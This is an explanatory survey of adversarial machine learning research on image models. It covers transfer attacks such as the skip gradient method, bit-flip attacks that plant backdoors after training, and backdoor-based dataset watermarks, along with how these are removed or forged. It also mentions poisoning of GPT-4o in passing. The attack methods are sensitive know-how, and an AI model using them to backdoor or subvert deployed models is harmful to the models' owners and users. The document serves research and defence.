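In 2021, Yang Bai, Yuyuan Zeng and colleagues, including Xia, introduced channel-wise activation suppressing to try to make networks more robust. Each layer of an image classifier has many channels, which respond to different patterns. Adversarial examples tend to activate channels that contribute little to the correct answer, so the method learns which channels matter for each class and turns down the others.

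*CIFS* (2021), which presents a related method from other researchers, supports the reasoning behind activation suppressing. In an adversarially trained network, adversarial images activate the relevant channels more strongly and the irrelevant ones less than they do in an ordinary network. This is evidence about channels in general and does not test activation suppressing itself. Testing it properly requires an adaptive attack that targets the suppressing component and the classifier together. An attack that ignores this component might fail only because its gradients are misleading, which would make the measured robust accuracy too high.

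### Adversarial examples that transfer

Attackers often can't see inside the model they want to fool, but they can make adversarial examples on a similar network of their own, called a surrogate, and hope the same images fool the target. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a simple way to make such images fool the target more often.

Many image networks consist of blocks that compute $z_{i+1}=z_i+f_{i+1}(z_i)$. The residual module $f_{i+1}$ transforms the block's input $z_i$, while a skip connection carries $z_i$ forward unchanged. When the attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss, the gradient flows back along both routes. The skip gradient method multiplies the part that passes through a residual module by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

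$$\nabla_x \ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\;\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1+\beta\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of blocks, and $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary gradient. With three blocks, multiplying out the product gives eight terms, one for each route back through the network. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the route through all three modules gets an eighth of its usual weight, while the route that skips them all keeps its full weight. The method changes the direction in which the attacker alters the image but not the surrogate's predictions. It therefore adds almost no computation and works with any gradient-based attack.

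In one test, the researchers made adversarial examples on DenseNet-201 and used them against Inception V3, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Ordinary PGD succeeded 36.0% of the time, and the skip gradient method 65.5%. Their explanation is that skip connections preserve simple, low-level features that different networks share, while residual modules add features more specific to the surrogate. Lowering $\beta$ too far weakens attacks made on DenseNets, presumably because the gradient then carries too little information about the class.

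Skip connections may not be essential to the effect. Three of the original researchers, without Xia, extended the method in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The method also worked on Inception networks that have no skip connections but have parallel routes of different lengths. Favouring short routes in general may therefore be what helps the attacker. The study also covers transformers and language models.

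The skip gradient method also improved attacks in later comparisons, but other methods have since outperformed it. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), adding it to an attack with momentum raised average success from 47.0% to 54.8%, and combining it with the paper's own technique gave 68.6%. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers eight ordinary networks, including the surrogate, and five defences. The skip gradient method averaged 46.5% success, compared with 86.4% for the best attack that modifies the surrogate. That attack first retrains the surrogate, so it takes more preparation than the skip gradient method, which changes one factor in the gradient.

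The method does much worse against adversarially trained targets. Wu and colleagues tested three such networks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, their method raised success against one of them from 12.5% to 31.6%. An existing attack designed for these targets reached 45.4% alone and 52.6% combined with theirs. Djilani and colleagues later tested Wu's method at a limit of 4/255 on seven newer adversarially trained models, and it succeeded less than 2% of the time on each. The smaller limit accounts for some of the difference, but transfer attacks in general failed in this test. An attacker may do better with an adversarially trained surrogate. Using one raised the success rate of another attack that manipulates skip connections from 0.5% to 8.2% against one of the strongest models.

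### Queries, image search and running costs

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on transfer. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the Square attack, which uses only queries, succeeded against the seven models between 9% and 21% of the time, far more often than any transfer attack. But sending many queries takes time and may expose the attacker. Yang Bai and colleagues, including Xia, therefore worked on reducing the number needed in a 2020 paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision.

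Tsinghua University also lists several attacks on image search among Xia's papers. Search systems based on deep hashing turn each image into a short string of bits and return the stored images with the most similar strings. A targeted attack (Jiawang Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes the query image so that the system returns images from a class the attacker chose. Kuofeng Gao and colleagues obtained a similar result with a clean-label backdoor.

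"Verbose images" (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that increases a model's energy use and response time rather than causing a wrong label. Small changes to an image make a model that describes pictures in words produce a much longer answer. The poisoning attack on GPT-4o had a similar aim but needed access to the fine-tuning data, whereas here the attacker only has to supply an image.

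### Flipping bits in a stored model

Unlike the attacks described so far, a bit-flip attack changes the model after training. The attacker flips a few of the bits that store the weights in a running computer's memory, and can leave the input unchanged. Many deployed models store each weight as a small whole number, often in eight bits. Flipping the most significant of these bits shifts the weight by half its range, so a single flip can have a large effect.

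In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) made a ResNet-18 classify every image of a hen as a goose by flipping just 27 of its 88 million weight bits. But the network's overall accuracy on ImageNet fell to 59.35%, roughly ten points below normal, so an owner who tested it again would probably notice.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, pursued a narrower goal that is easier to hide. The attacker wants the model to assign one particular, unaltered image to a chosen class and to behave normally on everything else. Earlier attacks mostly chose which bits to flip by rules of thumb, such as ranking them by gradient. Bai and colleagues treated the choice as an optimisation problem in which each bit is a 0-or-1 variable. One term of the objective favours the wrong answer on the chosen image, another penalises changes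 in the model's other answers, and a constraint limits the number of flips.

The later paper *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds an attack that uses a trigger. It jointly optimises the trigger and the choice of bits to flip, so the attacker obtains a backdoor without taking part in training. This resembles the backdoor survey's formula, except that the weights change after training.

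In *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), Dong, Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips to about one. Their attacker does take part in training, and prepares a model that behaves normally but differs from a malicious version by one critical bit on average. The victim downloads and deploys the normal model, and the attacker later flips the bit.

All these attacks assume that someone can change chosen bits in the memory of the victim's computer. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bit flips in a model's weights are feasible, but the attacker needs to know the model's exact weights and where each one is stored, and must be able to flip the right bits without disturbing others. Someone with full control of the machine could replace the model or falsify its answers instead. The small number of flips therefore matters mainly to an attacker who can cause a few precise errors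 in memory but cannot write to it freely, perhaps because they share the hardware with the victim.

The one-bit attack also assumes that the victim adopts a model the attacker trained. Such an attacker could have planted an ordinary backdoor instead, but by waiting to flip a bit, the attacker ensures that the malicious behaviour is absent when the victim inspects the model. A clean test before deployment is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

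An attack that flips few bits is also not necessarily hard to stop. The model's owner could detect even a single changed bit by repeatedly comparing a checksum of the weights in memory with one computed from the original file while the model is running. Many servers also use memory with error-correcting codes, Xia's original subject. These codes typically repair any single wrong bit in a block, so an attacker would have to cause several errors in the same block to get past them.

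## Proving ownership of datasets and models

Many public datasets are licensed for research but not commercial use. An owner who suspects a company of breaking the licence can usually only send inputs to the company's model and read its outputs. The owner can prepare for this by poisoning the dataset before releasing it. A network trained on the data in the ordinary way then learns a backdoor, which changes its outputs only when an input contains the trigger. The owner keeps the trigger secret and can later try it on the suspect model.

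### A backdoor as a watermark

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The owner stamps a trigger on some of the images (10% in the main experiments), changes their labels to a target class, and releases this version instead of the original. To test a suspect model, the owner picks ordinary images from other classes and queries the model with each one twice, first without the trigger and then with it. Let $P_b$ and $P_w$ be the probabilities that the model gives the target class in the two cases. The owner then runs a one-sided paired t-test of

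$$H_0:\; P_w = P_b+\tau \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\; P_w > P_b+\tau.$$

The margin $\tau$, 0.2 in the experiments, keeps small accidental effects of the trigger from counting as evidence. If the p-value is very low, the owner concludes that someone trained the model on the dataset.

In an invented example with five images, the suspect model gives the target class probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.03 without the trigger, and 0.95, 0.90, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.92 with it. The average rise is 0.89, which is 0.69 above the margin. The rises have a standard deviation of 0.063 and a standard error of 0.028, so $t$ is about 24 and the p-value is about 0.000008. In an innocent model, the trigger might move each probability up or down by one or two percentage points. The average rise would then be far below the margin, and the p-value would be close to 1.

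Li and colleagues used 100 images per test. For models trained on the marked data, the p-values ranged from $10^{-56}$ to $10^{-163}$ on CIFAR-10 and from $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-181}$ on part of ImageNet. For models trained on clean data, and for marked models tested with the wrong trigger, the p-value was always 1. The method also worked on text and graphs. Marking the data lowered benign accuracy by less than two points on images, but in one test on Reddit graphs it fell from 51.6% to 45.0%. CBW (2025), which Xia co-wrote, extends dataset watermarking to speaker verification.

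The evidence is weaker when a model returns only a label. Three of the eight p-values on ImageNet were between 0.014 and 0.018 in this setting. Li and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test here and advise owners to choose a target class near the middle of the list. The test treats class numbers as quantities, although they are arbitrary. Counting how many triggered images receive the target label would avoid this problem.

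The tiny p-values reflect the random choice of test images, and they shrink as the owner tests more images. For one mark on CIFAR-10, the p-value fell from $10^{-46}$ with 20 images to $10^{-149}$ with 140. These p-values do not measure the probability that the test would wrongly flag an innocent model. Estimating that probability would require many independently trained models, and the paper covers only a few for each dataset.

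### What "harmless" means

The mark puts a working backdoor into every model trained on the dataset, including those of users who respect the licence. Anyone who learns the trigger can make these models output the target class. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020), nevertheless called such marks harmless. In the later paper, Li and colleagues call a mark harmless if it lowers benign accuracy by less than a small threshold. Their marks mostly meet this definition, but the definition doesn't cover what happens when somebody uses the trigger.

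Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, responded to this objection by spreading the model's wrong answers across classes. In the simpler of two versions, the owner stamps the trigger on some images and gives each a random label. The other version keeps the correct labels and optimises the changes to the images. The owner then tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the true class by more than 0.25. The p-values for the two versions were $10^{-36}$ and $10^{-14}$ on CIFAR-10, and $10^{-10}$ and 0.0032 on part of ImageNet.

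"Harmless" here means that an attacker can't determine which wrong answer the trigger will produce. Li and colleagues measure this by computing the entropy of the model's predictions on the triggered images of each true class, then averaging over the classes. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0 for BadNets and 2.25 for random labels, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes (assuming natural logarithms). The clean-label version reached only 1.26, equivalent to an even spread over about three and a half classes. Its predictions were not much more scattered than those of two ordinary clean-label backdoors, which aim at a single class and scored 0.93 and 1.01.

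Even perfect scattering would prevent only some of the harm. The trigger still made the CIFAR-10 models misclassify about nine images in ten, and a car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whatever sign it mistakes it for. In *Domain Watermark* (2023), Guo, Yiming Li, Xia and colleagues accept this objection. They argue that a backdoor watermark can never be truly harmless because it works by causing errors.

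Their alternative makes marked models correctly classify images that other models get wrong. The owner first trains a small network to redraw images in a style that causes ordinary classifiers to misclassify them, while preserving what each image shows. The training minimises the information that the classifier's features for the redrawn image share with its features for the original. The owner doesn't release the redrawn images, because they would stand out in a dataset. Instead, the owner makes faint changes to 10% of the ordinary images, keeps their labels, and optimises the changes so that a network trained on the dataset also learns to classify the redrawn images. A further term in the optimisation limits the network's improvement on other unfamiliar styles, which would make the mark less distinctive.

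To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether it is about as confident in the true class on redrawn images as on the originals. Marked CIFAR-10 models classified 90% of the redrawn images correctly, compared with 13% for unmarked models. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 58% and 6%. The p-values for marked models were $10^{-54}$ on CIFAR-10 and $10^{-6}$ on Tiny-ImageNet, and no innocent model had a p-value below 0.90.

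Guo and colleagues define the harmful degree of a mark as the share of triggered or redrawn test images that the marked model gets wrong, judged by their true labels. They call a mark harmful if this share exceeds 0.5 and the marked model also makes more of these errors than an unmarked one.

| Watermark | Benign accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Harmful degree, CIFAR-10 | Benign accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Harmful degree, Tiny-ImageNet |
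|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.5% | 1.00 | 60.0% | 1.00 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 91.5% | 0.85 | 56.1% | 0.84 |
| Untargeted, clean labels | 86.3% | 0.89 | 51.8% | 0.81 |
| Domain watermark | 90.9% | 0.10 | 59.1% | 0.42 |

The model's harmful degree of 0.42 is close to its 41% error rate on ordinary Tiny-ImageNet images. Someone who discovers the secret style therefore gains almost no power to cause errors, and the claim of harmlessness largely holds. The drawback is that good performance is less distinctive than a strange error. A model with broad pre-training might handle the redrawn images well without ever having seen the dataset, and the test would wrongly identify it as trained on that data.

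### Tracing a stolen model

A thief may also steal the model itself, either by copying its files or, with only query access, by training a new model to imitate its answers. *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends a method for tracing such copies that the group first presented at the AAAI conference the same year.

Li and colleagues avoid using a backdoor watermark because it poses the security risk already described and may not survive when someone trains another model to imitate the original. They put a BadNets mark in a CIFAR-10 model, then imitated the model without any of its training data, as a thief might. The trigger worked 100% of the time on the original and 3.84% of the time on the copy. They also considered dataset inference, a method by Maini and colleagues that plants nothing and looks for traces of what a model learned from its private data. But when they trained models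 with different architectures on separate halves of CIFAR-10, dataset inference wrongly flagged them as stolen, apparently because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

MOVE plants a feature that the original data lacks. The owner repaints 10% of the training images in the style of an oil painting, keeps their labels, and trains the model on the mixture. The owner also trains a comparison model on the unaltered data, then trains a much simpler classifier to tell the two models apart by how their output probabilities change between an ordinary image and its painted version. If the owner can inspect the suspect model's weights, the classifier uses the signs of the gradients with respect to those weights instead. Finally, a paired test checks whether the classifier detects the protected model's trace more often in the suspect than in the comparison model.

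When the owner could only query a suspect CIFAR-10 model, MOVE's p-value was $10^{-74}$ for a direct copy and $10^{-24}$ for a model that imitated the original using the same training data. It was about 0.001 for a model trained on other images that the original had labelled, and 0.98 for an independent model. The BadNets mark clearly identified only the direct copy. But the painted images keep their labels, so MOVE doesn't teach the model an unusual label that the owner could check for, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work from labels alone. A thief could avoid the query-only test by withholding probabilities.

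MOVE also fails on a common kind of model, one pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, applied it to a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with the painted images. Even for a direct copy, the p-value was 0.55, apparently because the network's existing knowledge kept it from learning the style. Holmes doesn't alter the protected model, which is the strictest meaning of "harmless" in this work. It builds two comparison models to isolate what the protected model learned from its own data, as opposed to what any similar model would learn.

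### Removing or evading the mark

Backdoor watermarks work the same way as data poisoning, so a dishonest user of a marked dataset can use any good backdoor defence to remove them. In tests by Li and colleagues, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which isolates suspicious examples during training, found the marked samples in both image datasets, though not in text or graphs. In 2025, Xia's group published a paper on evading dataset copyright marks in text-to-image models.

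Li and colleagues report that their marks keep a success rate of at least 60% after fine-tuning. However, they retrained only the last layers, at the low learning rate from the end of normal training. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that many marks seemed to survive fine-tuning because researchers had tested only small learning rates. With a larger rate, the success of an ordinary model watermark (the word "TEST" on an image) fell from 99.6% to 56.8%, and a noise pattern did worse. They also found that shifting the weights by as little as 3% of their norm, in the direction most damaging to the mark, could erase it while benign accuracy stayed high.

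Their remedy applies adversarial weight perturbation to the mark. At each training step, they find the small weight shift that most damages the mark and train the network to keep the mark despite that shift. Across six removal attacks on CIFAR-10, the "TEST" mark's average loss fell from 59 points to 10. On part of ImageNet it fell from 78 to 39, so a determined thief could still often weaken the mark. Gan and colleagues admit that a real thief can change the weights by any amount that keeps the model accurate. The remedy also requires control over training, which the owner of a public dataset doesn't have.

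### False accusations and legal proof

The experiments so far assume an honest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies dishonest claimants. In its setting, a claimant must register the secret test images with a timestamp before the suspect model exists, which stops people from inventing a mark after seeing the model. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a claimant can make images that most models for a task will misclassify in the same way, register them as a watermark, and wait for a competitor to release a model. This worked against all five well-known schemes that Liu and colleagues tested, including dataset inference, and they also made a successful false claim against the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service.

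They did not test the group's dataset watermarks, but the same trick should work on those too. A universal adversarial perturbation registered as a trigger would raise the probability of the target class in a model never trained on the dataset, just as a real backdoor does in a model that was. Cheating with a domain watermark would be even easier, since the claimant only has to register a style that most models already handle well. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), which examines counterfeit watermarks, formally defines backdoor dataset watermarking with a verification step that takes only the suspect model, the trigger and the target label. This step does not check whether the trigger was ever in the released dataset.

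A judge could demand the released dataset and the timestamp, and also test the claimed mark on several models known to be independent. If the mark were only a universal perturbation or an easy style, it would affect those models too. But this check takes a lot of training, and the judge has to decide how strong a response counts as proof. According to Liu and colleagues, a low threshold makes false claims easy, while a high one lets thieves escape by weakening the mark slightly.

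Even an honest, well-run test shows only that a model responds to a mark, not who put the marked data into the training set or whether they had permission. For instance, a company's model might have picked up the mark because the company used it to imitate the outputs of another firm's licensed model. Settling these questions requires documents and witnesses, however small the p-value. In the MOVE paper, Li and colleagues propose an official body where companies would register a code computed from each commercial model's files. Its staff could then demand the registered model and test it with access to its internals, using query-only tests as a first check. They suggest MD5 for the code, which is a poor choice because people can easily construct two files with the same MD5 code.

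### A known trigger as an answer key

Backdoors are also useful for testing methods that explain a network's decisions by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. Normally nobody knows which pixels those are, so an explanation can't be checked. In a network with a backdoor, the trigger makes the network choose the target class, so a good explanation should highlight the trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) reports this test on seven explanation methods, only one of which found the whole trigger with high confidence. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses backdoors to evaluate explanation methods.

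The test works only if the network uses the whole trigger and nothing else, which may not be true of an ordinary backdoor. If one corner of a square patch is enough to activate the backdoor, an accurate explanation may highlight only that corner, and the tester will wrongly mark the explanation as incomplete. This could explain some of the poor scores in the 2020 test. At ICLR 2024, Xia and his co-authors therefore presented a "generalization-limited" backdoor watermark, which aims to make the network respond to the exact trigger and not to fragments or similar patterns. An attacker whose trigger must still work when captured by a camera wants the network to respond to such variations too.
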